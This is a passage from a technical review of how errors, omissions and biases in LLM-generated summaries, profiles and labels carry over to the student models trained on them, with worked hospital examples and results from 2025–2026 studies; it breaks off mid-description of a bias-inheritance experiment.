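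Human summaries are an imperfect standard for judging generators. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one discrepancy that mattered, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two datasets. Missing facts were the most common kind, but some notes also made tentative statements sound certain. In one, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. Some omissions are good editing, but a hospital that uses doctors' summaries as reference answers should check them against the source too.

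### Giving the generator less to read

Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) came closest to testing thin sources directly, in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*. They had small language models rewrite hospital notes of more than 2,000 words, either whole or in separate passages of about 150 words, which gave the model only a fragment of the patient's story at a time. Gemini 2.5 then split the originals and rewrites into single statements and compared them. Precision is the share of the rewrite's statements that the original supports, and recall is the share of the original's statements that the rewrite keeps.

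| Generator and input | Precision | Recall | Statements per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, whole note | 0.904 | 0.309 | 101 |
| Llama, short passages | 0.868 | 0.794 | 297 |
| Mistral, whole note | 0.959 | 0.719 | 186 |
| Mistral, short passages | 0.938 | 0.779 | 251 |

With less context, both models invented or distorted more and left out less. The rewrites also contained more statements, so the small drop in precision understates the increase in errors. Multiplying the averages suggests that unsupported statements rose from about 10 to 39 per note for Llama and from about 8 to 16 for Mistral. Most of Llama's increase came from writing nearly three times as much, and the rest from being less accurate. The sample was small and these are older models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the direction of the change is more useful than the rates.

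A hospital could avoid that trade-off by giving the generator the whole note for context and asking it to rewrite one passage at a time.

Sometimes the missing facts are in another document. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) examined notes that a language model had drafted from recordings of 3,000 primary-care visits. A second model classified why each missing fact was absent from the drafts, and 32.9% of these facts, such as medication doses, were only in the patient's electronic record. The drafting model can't report a dose that nobody mentioned during the visit, so the hospital should either supply the record or not ask for doses.

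### Working from a name or a short history

A language model asked to describe a gene may be given only the gene's name. In *Embeddings from language models are good learners for single-cell data analysis*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present scELMo, which uses such descriptions to analyse gene activity in cells. To choose a model to write the descriptions, they had eight language models describe 20 genes and 20 proteins, and one expert compared the answers with the NCBI and GeneCards databases. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the most accurate. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date.

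The check gave a description 1 if it contained the correct information and 0 if it didn't, so a description that gave a gene's real function and then invented another could still get full marks. It also covered only twenty genes, so even a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The expert gave lower scores to descriptions from two prompts that were more elaborate, one of which asked for step-by-step reasoning.

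GPT-3.5's repeated descriptions of the same gene were very similar, with cosine similarities above 0.9, but a model can repeat a mistake just as consistently. Good results on a final task don't show that the descriptions are accurate either. When Liu and colleagues replaced the gene embeddings with random numbers, scELMo's accuracy at identifying pancreas cells barely changed, from 97.0% to 96.8%, though for blood cells it fell from 95.5% to 90.3%. For recently discovered genes, they report that GPT-3.5 gave no meaningful information but didn't make up functions. That is what we'd want, but a student model still learns nothing about those genes from the text.

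Online shops and streaming services face a similar problem with new customers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProEx* that a single request can produce an unreliable profile when a customer's history is short or complicated, which is one reason they generate several profiles per person. Their plot of the embeddings shows the original profiles clustered around one central region, which they attribute to a bias toward popular tastes. We would expect this clustering if the generator describes a typical customer whenever it has little information about the real one, but they don't show that the customers in that region are the ones with short histories.

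A short history can still produce a useful profile. In *PersonaFactor* (2026), personalised answers improved quickly over the first few items of history and then levelled off. *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models* (2026) used profiles to simulate readers' choices of books. With only five past items, simulations based on a generated profile scored about 0.62, compared with 0.60 for the raw list. Neither result shows how much of a profile is true, because a guess that someone has ordinary tastes will often predict their choices quite well.

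The number of items in a source is also a poor guide to whether it has enough information for a good summary. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (Sguerra, Epure and colleagues, 2025), 64 employees of the music service Deezer rated profiles written from 15 of their own most-played tracks. Ratings were about the same whether the tracks came from the past month or the past year. People with narrow tastes gave higher ratings than people with broad ones, probably because 15 tracks cover one genre better than ten. Profiles with more rap also scored lower, even after adjustment for the listener's usual tastes, so the quality of the text varied systematically with the kind of music.

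One participant noticed that longer, more detailed profiles contained more invented track names and wrong genres. In one example, a listener had played an instrumental cover of the dance track "Feel So Close", which the database listed as electronic dance music. Llama's profile presented it as evidence of a taste for "calming and atmospheric soundscapes". The listener gave that profile 4 out of 7 and gave 7 to a shorter one by Gemini.

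Falling back on what is typical isn't wrong in itself, provided the system does it openly. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDER*, built a recommender that separates two reasons for uncertainty: the customer's choices look random, or there is too little evidence to judge. When both apply, it mixes general popularity into its ranking:

$$\text{score}=(1-\lambda)\times\text{model's score}+\lambda\times\text{popularity}$$

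The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the ranking relies on popularity. GUIDER ranks products and doesn't write profiles, but its formula separates what came from the customer from what came from everyone else. A written profile mixes the two, so someone reading "enjoys popular thrillers" can't tell how much came from each.

### What to ask the generator for

The simplest improvement is to let the generator answer "not stated". If the prompt requires it to pick a side, it will pick one even when the source doesn't take one. Some indirect evidence suggests that marking gaps helps. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could identify what had been removed from a text. The models did badly, but they did much better when a placeholder marked each gap.

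Leaving a blank where information was removed may not stop a model from inventing it. The hospital notes that Liu, Soni and Nguyen used had underscores in place of names and dates, and the models sometimes made up names and dates, much as GPT-4 filled in redactions in the emergency department study. Underscores look like blanks to complete, so it is probably safer to replace them with words such as "date removed" and tell the generator to copy those words.

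However, the student shouldn't train on the words "not stated", because they describe the note, and the scan may still show the side. If the phrase stays in an alignment target, training pushes the student to find something in the scan that depends only on what the doctor wrote down. It's better for the generator to put each item in its own field, so that the team can delete the empty fields before embedding the text.

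The generator can be less specific instead of guessing or leaving a gap. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, call this *selective abstraction*. Their method splits a generated text into single claims and has the model rate its confidence in each one. For any claim rated below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of increasingly vague versions, ending with no claim at all, and rates those too. The method keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold, and the model combines the resulting claims into a new text.

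With a threshold of 85%, the summary of the note about the dull sound would still include "fluid around the right lung", which is at 97%. In the summary of the weak note, where that claim is at 64%, "fluid around one lung" would replace it, so the two summaries would no longer be identical.

Goren and colleagues tested this on biographies and other factual answers written by five models. They measured the share of false claims and the amount of information each text retained. A claim that fits fewer things has more information. Its score is $1-\log n/\log N$, where $n$ is the number of things it fits out of $N$. "Born in London" fits 20,313 of the 12.4 million people in the Wikidata database and scores 0.39, while "born in England" fits 135,340 and scores 0.28.

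Making doubtful claims vaguer gave a lower error rate than deleting them. Averaged across different levels of retained information, the rate was about 21% lower for the biographies and 13% lower for the other answers. Telling the model to match its level of detail to its confidence worked less well, with an error rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher at the same amount of retained information.

These experiments didn't test the method on summaries, where it needs a change. The method has the model estimate how likely a claim is to be true, but a summary should contain only what the source supports. The generator with a 90% prior for the right side reaches 92% after the weak note, so its guess would pass the threshold almost entirely because of that prior. A prompt for summaries should have the model rate how strongly the note supports the claim, which is closer to the likelihood ratio. A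 ratio of 1.2 would then fail whatever the prior.

Belem and colleagues tried to preserve doubts expressed in the source by adding three instructions to the prompt: keep the meaning, don't add unsupported content, and keep the original level of certainty. With all three, the share of scientific sentences whose certainty changed fell to 40.1% for paraphrases, from 50.6%, and to 41.9% for newspaper-style rewrites, from 64.3%. The remaining changes were split roughly equally between increases and decreases in certainty. Only the instruction about certainty corrected the tendency toward overconfidence. The other two reduced changes in both directions without correcting it, so a general warning against hallucination isn't a substitute.

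Some other prompting advice is less well supported. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, found that repeating one or two sentences of an abstract in the prompt made summaries share more words with the abstract, even when they chose the sentences at random. But their study covered only eight abstracts, and a summary that copies most of its source can still contain invented claims.

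Using a larger model does not reliably preserve the uncertainty in a source. When paraphrasing radiology sentences, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty in 19.0% of cases and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini in 11.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 27.4% of cases, only slightly less often than the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, at 29.1%. With repeated paraphrasing, the share of sentences whose certainty Haiku had raised grew from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. If a hospital uses separate models to extract findings, summarise them and tidy the wording, it should compare the final text with the doctor's note, not just with the previous model's output.

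## What training does with omissions, random errors and systematic errors

Even with careful prompting, some summaries are incomplete and others are wrong. Training on them teaches the student their systematic errors, and it can also remove information that the summaries omit or get wrong at random.

### Attributes that are missing or altered

The most developed theory of this comes from Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*. They treat a picture as the product of a few underlying attributes, such as shape, size and colour, plus details that no text would describe, such as camera noise. The picture reflects every attribute, but the text can depart from it in two ways. *Selection bias* leaves attributes out, and *perturbation bias* alters some of those that remain. In their example, the picture shows a large black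 cat and the text describes a red cat. The size is missing, the colour is wrong, and only the shape comes through intact. (Despite its name, perturbation bias is random in this theory and doesn't lean in any direction.)

Their theorem concerns a simplified version of the contrastive loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-g(t)\rVert-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(f(x))+H(g(t))\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the picture's embedding, $g(t)$ is the text's embedding, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. $H$ is entropy, which measures how widely and evenly the embeddings spread out. The first term pulls each picture's embedding toward that of its own text, and the entropy terms stop the embeddings from bunching together.

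According to the theorem, when this loss is as low as possible, a picture's embedding depends only on the attributes that the text mentions and never alters. The embedding of the cat picture therefore depends only on the cat's shape.

Suppose the picture's embedding reflected size as well as shape. Two pictures that differed only in the size of the cat would have different embeddings but could have the same text. One text embedding can't match both, so the loss could be lower. Now suppose the picture's embedding reflected colour. The same black cat could be paired with one text containing the word "black" and another containing "red". Both texts would need the same embedding to match the picture, so the text encoder would have to ignore colour, and the picture's embedding would then have to ignore it too. An embedding based on shape alone avoids both mismatches, and the entropy terms prevent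 it from ignoring shape as well.

Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't change this result. The theorem describes the best embedding for an unlimited supply of such pairs, so a larger dataset only brings the student closer to that embedding.

### How far the theorem applies

Cai and colleagues point out that the real contrastive loss doesn't necessarily have the same minimum as their simplified one. The difference matters for random errors. Under the real loss, the ideal score for a picture $x$ and a text $t$ is proportional to

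$$\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(t)}$$

which compares how often the text accompanies this picture with how often it appears overall. Ren and colleagues rely on the same ratio in their work on shopper profiles. Suppose half the cats are black and half are white, and the text gets the colour wrong 30% of the time. The ratio for the word "black" is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for a black cat and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for a white one. An ideal student would still use colour, but with less confidence. The theorem therefore probably overstates how completely random errors remove an attribute.

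It also assumes that the embedding has exactly as many numbers as there are intact attributes, which leaves no room for unreliable attributes. Real embeddings usually have more numbers than that. Finally, it assumes that training adjusts both encoders. In the hospital's chain the text encoder is fixed, so it can't learn to ignore a word that is often wrong, and the student has to learn a compromise between the conflicting texts.

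Finally, an attribute that the embedding doesn't use directly may still be predictable from a correlated one that the text mentions. In slides from November 2025, Cai and colleagues wrote that the model "provably learns to discard" omitted and altered attributes. The theorem in their revised paper is narrower and rules out only a direct dependence on those attributes. The revision also weakens the guarantee for the intact attributes, because two quite different values can end up with the same embedding.

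### Tests with known attributes

Cai and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated data with ten numerical attributes. In one experiment, six attributes appeared correctly in the text, two had random noise added with a probability of 75%, and two were missing. After training the model with a practical contrastive loss, they used a small predictor to estimate each attribute from the picture's embedding. An $R^2$ score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

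| Attribute in the text | Score when attributes are independent | Score when attributes are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Randomly altered | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.57 to 0.68 |
| Missing | 0.00 | 0.64 |

When the attributes were independent, the result matched the theorem's prediction almost exactly. When they were correlated, the predictor recovered a good deal of the information that the text had lost. However, the embedding had only six numbers, one for each intact attribute. A larger embedding might have kept some of the information that the altered attributes still carried.

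Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern in real photographs, using 460,800 images of objects whose attributes vary independently and texts written from templates. To alter an attribute, they replaced its value in the text with a randomly chosen one 90% of the time. The replacement could be the original value, so with three possible background colours the text still named the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 30%. Even so, the embeddings retained little information about the altered attributes. A small lead for the correct value may not be enough in practice, especially when stronger signals compete for the same space.

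In a third set, of computer-generated scenes, an object's colour depended partly on its position. Colour became partly predictable once the texts mentioned the object's horizontal position, although no text mentioned colour. Similarly, if a hospital's summaries never mentioned smoking but did mention emphysema, a lung disease that smoking often causes, the student could still learn to recognise smokers.

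### Why more captions may not help

Real captions rarely omit an attribute every time. Cai and colleagues examined OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on about 400 million captioned web images. On average, 2.16% of the captions mentioned a given colour, while far fewer mentioned a given emotion or personality trait. OpenCLIP was also worse at recognising emotions and traits than animals and objects. In their 2025 slides, they called selection bias "a primary factor" in the quality of such models, but in the revised paper they present the comparison only as a description. Emotions are harder to see than animals, and people disagree more about how to label them, so omission may explain only part of the difference.

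Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. They studied four kinds of information that people tend to leave out of captions: where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what happened before or after, and what is absent. Someone describing a photo will usually write "a cat and a dog" without saying which is on the left. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of captions in a large web collection describe a spatial relation. In the training text of LLaVA-1.5, which includes captions written by a language model, the figure was 4.7%, and only 1.4% of the text described something absent.

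On tests of these four skills, open models scored an average of 54 points below people. Larger models and larger datasets didn't close the gap, and neither did adding captions translated from other languages. Changing the instructions to caption writers was more effective. For the same collection of photos, some existing instructions produced two to three times as many mentions of number and position as others. Kamath and colleagues also wrote new instructions that prompted writers to mention what was absent and the order of events, and training on such captions improved the models' reasoning.

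This agrees with the theorem's prediction about more data, although these captions occasionally mention the missing information. For a hospital, the most important parts of a report are often which side of the body a finding is on and which diseases are absent. If the prompt asks only for a description of the patient's condition, the summaries may leave out both, and a million more summaries from the same prompt will have the same gap. The prompt should ask for these details wherever the source provides them.

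### Leaving something out on purpose

Omission can also be useful. If an attribute's link to the answer will change after training, the student may do better not to rely on it. Cai and colleagues prove a version of this under the same assumptions as their main theorem. They show that if the text omits or randomly alters exactly these unstable attributes, the best embedding depends only on the stable ones.

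They tested the idea by training a classifier on the simulated embeddings and then distorting the ninth and tenth attributes in the test data. The correct answer depended only on the first five attributes. Students did better on the distorted data when their training texts had omitted or altered well-chosen attributes. Without the distortion, students that predicted numerical outcomes did better when the texts mentioned more attributes. Deliberate omission can therefore worsen predictions on undistorted data, and the hospital needs to know in advance which attributes are unstable.

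For example, a hospital's notes might often name the clinic that referred the patient. If the hospital plans to reorganise its clinics, it could leave their names out of the summaries so that the student has less reason to tell them apart. The student can still learn to distinguish a clinic if its patients or scans are distinctive in other ways, so the hospital would have to test whether the clinic is predictable from the embeddings. The 2025 slides proposed leaving stereotypes out of captions to "provably prevent" a model from encoding them, but the revised paper warns that omission alone doesn't ensure this.

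### A thousand scans

The theorem relies on the strict assumptions that the choice of which attributes to alter doesn't depend on the picture and that any value can replace any other. A generator whose sources contain little information breaks both assumptions, because it makes most of its wrong guesses where the evidence is poor, and those guesses tend to be wrong in the same direction.

Without these conditions, the student might learn an altered attribute instead of dropping it. For example, if the generator called every black cat "red" and used "red" for no other cat, the texts would never conflict. The student could then match black cats to "red" perfectly, and would learn the colour under the wrong name.

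Notes that leave out details cause a partial version of this problem. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans of patients with fluid around one lung, 600 on the right and 400 on the left. In 200 cases, 120 right-sided and 80 left-sided, the note doesn't give the side, and the generator writes "right" for all of them. The other 800 summaries give the correct side in 95% of right-sided cases and 95% of left-sided cases.

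| True side | Summary has "left" | Summary has "right" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (400 scans) | 304 | 96 | 76% |
| Right (600 scans) | 24 | 576 | 96% |

If the 200 thin notes come from all over the hospital, nothing in a scan shows whether its note was thin. Most left-sided scans still have the correct label. A student that learns the most common label for each kind of scan will label all 1,000 scans correctly, even though 120 of its training labels were wrong.

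The student will still be less confident about left-sided fluid, giving it a probability of 76%, compared with 96% for right-sided fluid. If the hospital acts only on answers above 80%, it will ignore every left-sided case.

Now suppose all 200 thin notes come from one clinic with an older scanner, whose images look different. The student can learn to report the true side everywhere else and "right" for every scan from this clinic. It then gets all 80 of the clinic's left-sided scans wrong, but its overall accuracy is 92%, which could easily hide the problem. With ten times as many scans from the same places, it would make 800 such mistakes.

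This can happen even when some of the clinic's notes give the side. If the summaries of those notes are still 95% correct, most left-sided scans get the wrong label once about 47% of the clinic's notes omit the side.

The outcome would be different if the clinic's labels were all correct at first and a random 40% were then reversed. The number of wrong labels would be the same, but most labels for each side would still be correct. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which the generator has no information about the side and outputs "right" at random 60% of the time. The table shows expected counts and assumes that the student has enough data to learn the most common label for each side in this clinic.

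| How the clinic's labels arise | Left-sided scans labelled "left" (of 80) | Right-sided scans labelled "right" (of 120) | Wrong labels | Scans the student gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "right" | 0 | 120 | 80 | 80 |
| True side, reversed 40% of the time | 48 | 72 | 80 | 0 |
| Random guess, "right" 60% of the time | 32 | 72 | 96 | 80 |

Labels reversed at random still depend on the true side, so as a group they carry information about it. A generator with no evidence of the side can only guess, and its guesses don't carry that information. If it guessed "right" for 60% of this clinic's scans, matching the true rate, the student would learn to be 60% confident in "right" instead of certain, but it wouldn't learn which scans are left-sided.

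Leaving the side out of those 200 summaries is safer. Then 95% of the left-sided scans whose summaries mention a side would have the correct one. The student would have to apply what it learned from other scans to those from the unusual clinic, which might work if the images are similar enough. There is still a risk that the student learns to omit the side for scans from this clinic. Cai and colleagues leave this kind of non-random omission to future work.

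### Random errors and a language model's errors

A student can recover from random reversals because they don't change which of two classifiers looks better on average. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains this result for labels with two possible values. Suppose each label has the same chance $\eta$ of being reversed, and a classifier is wrong on a share $R$ of cases. The classifier disagrees with a label when it is wrong and the label is intact, or when it is right and the label is reversed. The total rate of disagreement is

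$$R(1-\eta)+(1-R)\eta=\eta+(1-2\eta)R$$

As long as $\eta$ is below one half, a classifier with a lower true error rate also disagrees with fewer of the noisy labels. At $\eta = 0.4$, a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 42% of the labels, and one that is wrong 30% of the time disagrees with 46%. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 4, so telling them apart reliably takes roughly $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, or 25, times as many examples as it would with clean labels. More data therefore helps with random errors, but not with omissions or systematic errors.

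The formula applies only if the error rate is the same for every example. In the clinic where every summary gives the side as "right", the error rate is 0% for right-sided scans and 100% for left-sided ones. The hospital's overall error rate of 12% doesn't show this difference.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, compared a language model's errors with random ones. They had GPT-4o-mini assign categories to items such as books from their titles and descriptions, measured its error rate, and made other sets of labels with the same rate. In one, each wrong label was picked at random from the other categories. In another, each category had one fixed wrong alternative, but the items to mislabel were still picked at random. The table gives the accuracy of a student that uses both an item's own features and its links to other items.

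| Dataset | Share of labels wrong | Correct labels (%) | Random errors (%) | Fixed wrong category (%) | GPT-4o-mini's errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History (books) | 32.2% | 83.2 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 66.5 |
| Photo | 35.6% | 73.3 | 72.3 | 66.1 | 59.3 |
| WikiCS | 30.9% | 78.4 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 65.1 |
| Cora-ML (research papers) | 30.6% | 87.0 | 73.6 | 66.5 | 70.3 |

For the history books, random errors in almost a third of the labels reduced performance by less than one percentage point. The wrong labels were scattered across so many of the twelve categories that the correct one was still far more common than any other. When all of a category's errors went to the same wrong category, performance fell by about four points. With GPT-4o-mini's errors it fell by almost 17, so the direction of the errors alone can't explain the drop. It also matters that they fall on particular kinds of book,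 which the student can recognise.

When Kim and colleagues repeated the labelling ten times on Cora-ML, GPT-4o-mini tended to get the same items wrong, and its errors favoured a few plausible categories. Among the history books, it put *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East" instead of "World". A student model that learns to do the same with other books on Islam is following its training labels correctly. The student trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels for the history books was about as accurate as the labels (66.5% against 67.8%), as we'd expect if it had learned most of the mistakes.

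The results vary between datasets, and on Cora-ML a fixed wrong category did more harm than GPT-4o-mini's errors. The results also concern short labels, not summaries. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) found a similar unevenness in labels from a different model, Llama-3-70b. Their overall error rate was about the same as that of artificial noise, but their accuracy varied more between categories.

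Errors that depend on the input can come from degraded inputs as well as from a language model's habits. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes a way to create such errors by degrading the inputs, for example with specks that gradually fill the gaps in an image of a digit. A thin note is similar, because the missing information determines which mistakes are likely. Researchers could use this kind of benchmark to study thin sources, since they can control how much information is missing and see which errors follow.

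### Does matching two sources remove noise?

Some researchers are more optimistic about generated text. Ren and colleagues, for example, argue that matching a shopper's embedding to a generated profile filters out misclicks and other noise from purchase logs. The profile and the purchases should both reflect the shopper's real tastes, while a misclick should appear only in the purchases, so an embedding that keeps what the two have in common should contain less noise.

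Their theorem makes this formal. Let $e$ be the embedding learned from purchases and $s$ the embedding of the profile. They add a hidden variable $z$, a "prior belief" that is useful for recommendation by definition, and look for the $e$ that makes $z$ and $s$ most probable together. They conclude that this is equivalent to maximising the *mutual information* between $e$ and $s$:

$$I(e;s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(e\mid s)}{p(e)}\right]$$

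A second theorem shows that minimising the contrastive loss raises a lower bound on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

The weak point is $z$. The proof sums over all its possible values, so it disappears from the final expression, and the formula rewards any information that $e$ and $s$ share, useful or not. That shared information is useful is an assumption of the theorem, and the proof doesn't establish it. (The proof also replaces an average probability with an average logarithm, and the two don't always have the same maximum.)

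Suppose half of a shop's customers have short histories, and the generator writes "enjoys popular thrillers" for all of them and for no one else. The purchase log shows who has a short history, so the student can predict exactly who gets this profile. The log and the profile then share one bit of information, even if none of these customers likes thrillers. Maximising mutual information would preserve that bit along with the customers' real tastes. This is the same problem as the clinic where every summary has "right".

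The argument is stronger when the errors in the two sources are unrelated. But each profile here is based on a sample of the products in the shopper's log, so a misclick can end up in both the log and the profile.

To test their method with noisy data, Ren and colleagues added fake purchases equal to 5 to 25% of the training set. The recommender with profiles outperformed the one without them at every noise level, which supports the claim that profiles help when purchases are noisy. But the researchers don't mention rewriting the profiles from the altered logs, so the profiles probably remained clean. The test doesn't show what happens when the profiles themselves contain errors.

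Other work also questions whether matching keeps the useful information and removes the rest. *Not All Pairs Align* (2026), which concerns video and sound, calls the underlying belief the "multiview redundancy assumption". It argues that matching every pair strongly can mislead a model, because some sounds have little to do with the picture. *To Align or Not to Align* (Fang, Zhang and Chan, 2025) introduces a way to vary the strength of matching during training, since the best strength may depend on how much information the two sources share. *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck* (2025) argues that the contrastive loss alone can leave irrelevant details from each source in the embeddings, and adds a penalty to remove them.

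Ren and colleagues' recommender has some protection against bad profiles because it trains on purchases as well as on matching the profile text. On Amazon book data, the profile embeddings alone found only 2.0% of the relevant books in the top 20 recommendations, compared with 14.1% for a standard recommender trained on purchases. Most of the useful information in the combined system must therefore come from the purchases, which can contradict a false profile. The purchase signal is weak for customers with short histories, and a hospital student model that trains only by matching summaries has no second signal.

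A better test of the noise argument would damage the profiles and leave the purchases unchanged. Researchers could give the same generic profile to every customer with a short history in one run, and to an equal number of randomly chosen customers in another. If matching removes noise, the recommendations from both runs should be about as good as those from a run with accurate profiles.

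## How much of the generator's error and bias reaches the student

In the clinic example, the student copied the generator's mistakes because it could recognise the scans where those mistakes occurred. Researchers can measure how much real students copy by giving the generator and the student the same test items and comparing their mistakes on each one. Biases that appear only across thousands of summaries need other methods.

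### Tracing errors one by one

In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) had large language models find the names in four collections of English text and label each by type, such as person or place. They then trained much smaller models on those labels to do the same task. The F1 scores below combine the share of reported names that are correct with the share of real names that the model found. A perfect score is 100.

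| Text | Student, clean labels | Student, generator's labels | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoiseBench | 94.8 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals) | 85.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| OntoNotes | 82.0 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| Wikigold | 79.7 | 70.3 | 73.4 |

The students scored within about 3 points of their generator on all four, and 9 to 17 points below students trained on clean labels. Merdjanovska and colleagues then checked how many of the students' errors were in places where the generator had also made an error on the test text.

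| Student's error | Share where the generator also erred |
|---|---|
| Wrong boundary, such as "York" for "New York" | 81% |
| Missed name | 79% |
| Invented name | 63% |
| Wrong type | 55% |

The student never trained on the generator's labels for the test text, so it can't have memorised these particular mistakes. Either it learned to make the same kinds of mistakes from the generator's training labels, or the same names are hard for both models.

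A student can share 80% of its misses with the generator without copying any of them. Suppose a test has 1,000 names, and 200 of them are hard, such as nicknames or odd abbreviations. The generator misses 90% of the hard names and 2.5% of the easy ones, for a total of 200 misses. A student that learned from perfect labels but has the same miss rates also misses 200. Even if their misses are otherwise unrelated, we'd expect both models to miss 162 of the hard names, which is 81% of the student's misses.

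Merdjanovska and colleagues don't report the same overlap for a student trained on clean labels, which would serve as a control, but their scores allow a rough estimate of how much the labels matter. On OntoNotes, the student fell 34.5 points short of a perfect score when trained on generated labels and 18.0 points short when trained on clean labels, so clean labels removed about half of the shortfall. They also removed about half on BC5CDR, two thirds on NoiseBench and a third on Wikigold. The rest of the shortfall remained even with clean labels, so it would be wrong to attribute every shared mistake to the generator.

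Another of their experiments supports the view that wrong labels cause much of the damage. They used clean labels to find the wrong ones in NoiseBench and left those words out of training. The student then did almost as well as with clean labels. (That isn't a practical method, since anyone with clean labels could train on them directly.)

The overlap figures give the share of the student's errors that coincide with the generator's, but a team choosing a generator would like to know what share of the generator's errors the student will repeat. The two shares should be similar overall when the models make about the same number of errors, but they could differ for a particular kind of error. The figures also count two errors as a match if they occur in the same place, even if the models gave the same company two different wrong types.

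Some kinds of error overlap more than others, for plausible reasons that nobody has tested here. In this task, a word without a label counts as an example of "not a name", so a missed name teaches the student to miss similar ones. Where a name starts and ends is partly a matter of convention, which the student can learn only from the labels. Small models may also confuse types of name regardless of the labels.

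People can help to estimate how much error comes from the task itself. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, give the model's labelling task to people who had no part in writing the reference answers. If people make errors at a rate $h$ and the model at a rate $m$, their formula attributes this much of the model's error rate to the task:

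$$m\times\frac{h}{h+m}$$

With rates of 10% for people and 20% for the model, the task accounts for 6.7 percentage points and the model for the other 13.3. The formula uses only totals, so it gives the same answer whether people and the model fail on the same items or on different ones. Comparing individual items would be better for tracing errors to a student. A name that people, the generator and a student trained on clean labels all miss is probably just hard.

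### Biases that show only across many summaries

We can detect bias in generated profiles by comparing thousands of them with the facts. One profile isn't enough, because its guess that a film fan is a man may be right. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) made this comparison for LLMRec, a recommender that trains on profiles written by GPT-4o. The profiles included guesses about 5,400 users of the film site MovieLens, whose real age, gender and occupation were on record.

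| Guess | Wrong | Different when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 93% | 15% |
| Age | 74% | 21% |
| Gender | 25% | 2% |

A viewing history contains very little information about someone's job. GPT-4o's guess was often "film critic", which isn't one of the occupations in the dataset. The guess changed for only 15% of users, so roughly three quarters or more must have received the same wrong occupation both times. A student can learn systematic errors like these.

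The guesses about gender also depended on the product. GPT-4o described 86% of the MovieLens users as men, but only 12% of customers in a set of Amazon book purchases. Most MovieLens users in the data are men, but fewer than 86%. The Amazon data doesn't record gender, so we can't tell how many of the guesses about those customers were wrong. But a recommender trained on both sets of profiles could easily learn that book buyers are women and film viewers are men.

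Park and colleagues also found that LLMRec recommended more popular items than users went on to choose, for films, books and local businesses. They then simulated five periods in which users accepted every recommendation and the system retrained on the results. The bias toward popular items grew, and the error rate for occupations stayed above 93%. Park and colleagues call this a stress test because real users don't accept every recommendation.

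It's less clear how much of the popularity bias came from the generated text. Park and colleagues compared the recommendations with users' real choices, but ordinary recommenders also tend to favour popular items. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that language models often have a weaker popularity bias than traditional systems, although they can also amplify it. We need to compare the same recommender with and without profiles, as in the three-way comparison described earlier.

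In the Deezer study, listeners with mainstream tastes and listeners with obscure ones gave their profiles similar ratings. But when Sguerra and colleagues trained a recommender on the profiles, it worked better for people who preferred popular tracks. The study was small and didn't test a version without profiles, so it doesn't prove that the profiles caused the difference. It does show that asking people whether their profiles are accurate can miss a difference in how well the trained system works for them.

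Generated text can also reduce variety. A few guesses about users dominated the profiles in EchoTrace, and a few genres dominated the artificial purchases in a second system. If most customers get similar profiles, the student has less information to tell them apart. There is little direct evidence of how far this carries over, apart from the bunched embeddings in one of Katalyst's five runs. Favoured phrasing carries over more visibly to students that write text, as when CellWhisperer invented the ages and sexes of cell donors.

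### Bias inheritance

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, varied the amount of biased text directly. They had Llama-3.1-8B write new training examples and then trained the same model on a mixture of these and real text. The generated share was

$$\gamma=\frac{\text{generated examples}}{\text{all examples}}$$

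and they tried values of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50%.

The gender experiments used 3,600 short biographies of people in six professions, including nurses and software engineers. Most of the prompts were designed to introduce a bias, either openly or through cues such as a person's name. A "neutral" prompt asked for biographies without any mention of gender. The trained model had to identify people's professions, recommend salaries and choose job candidates.

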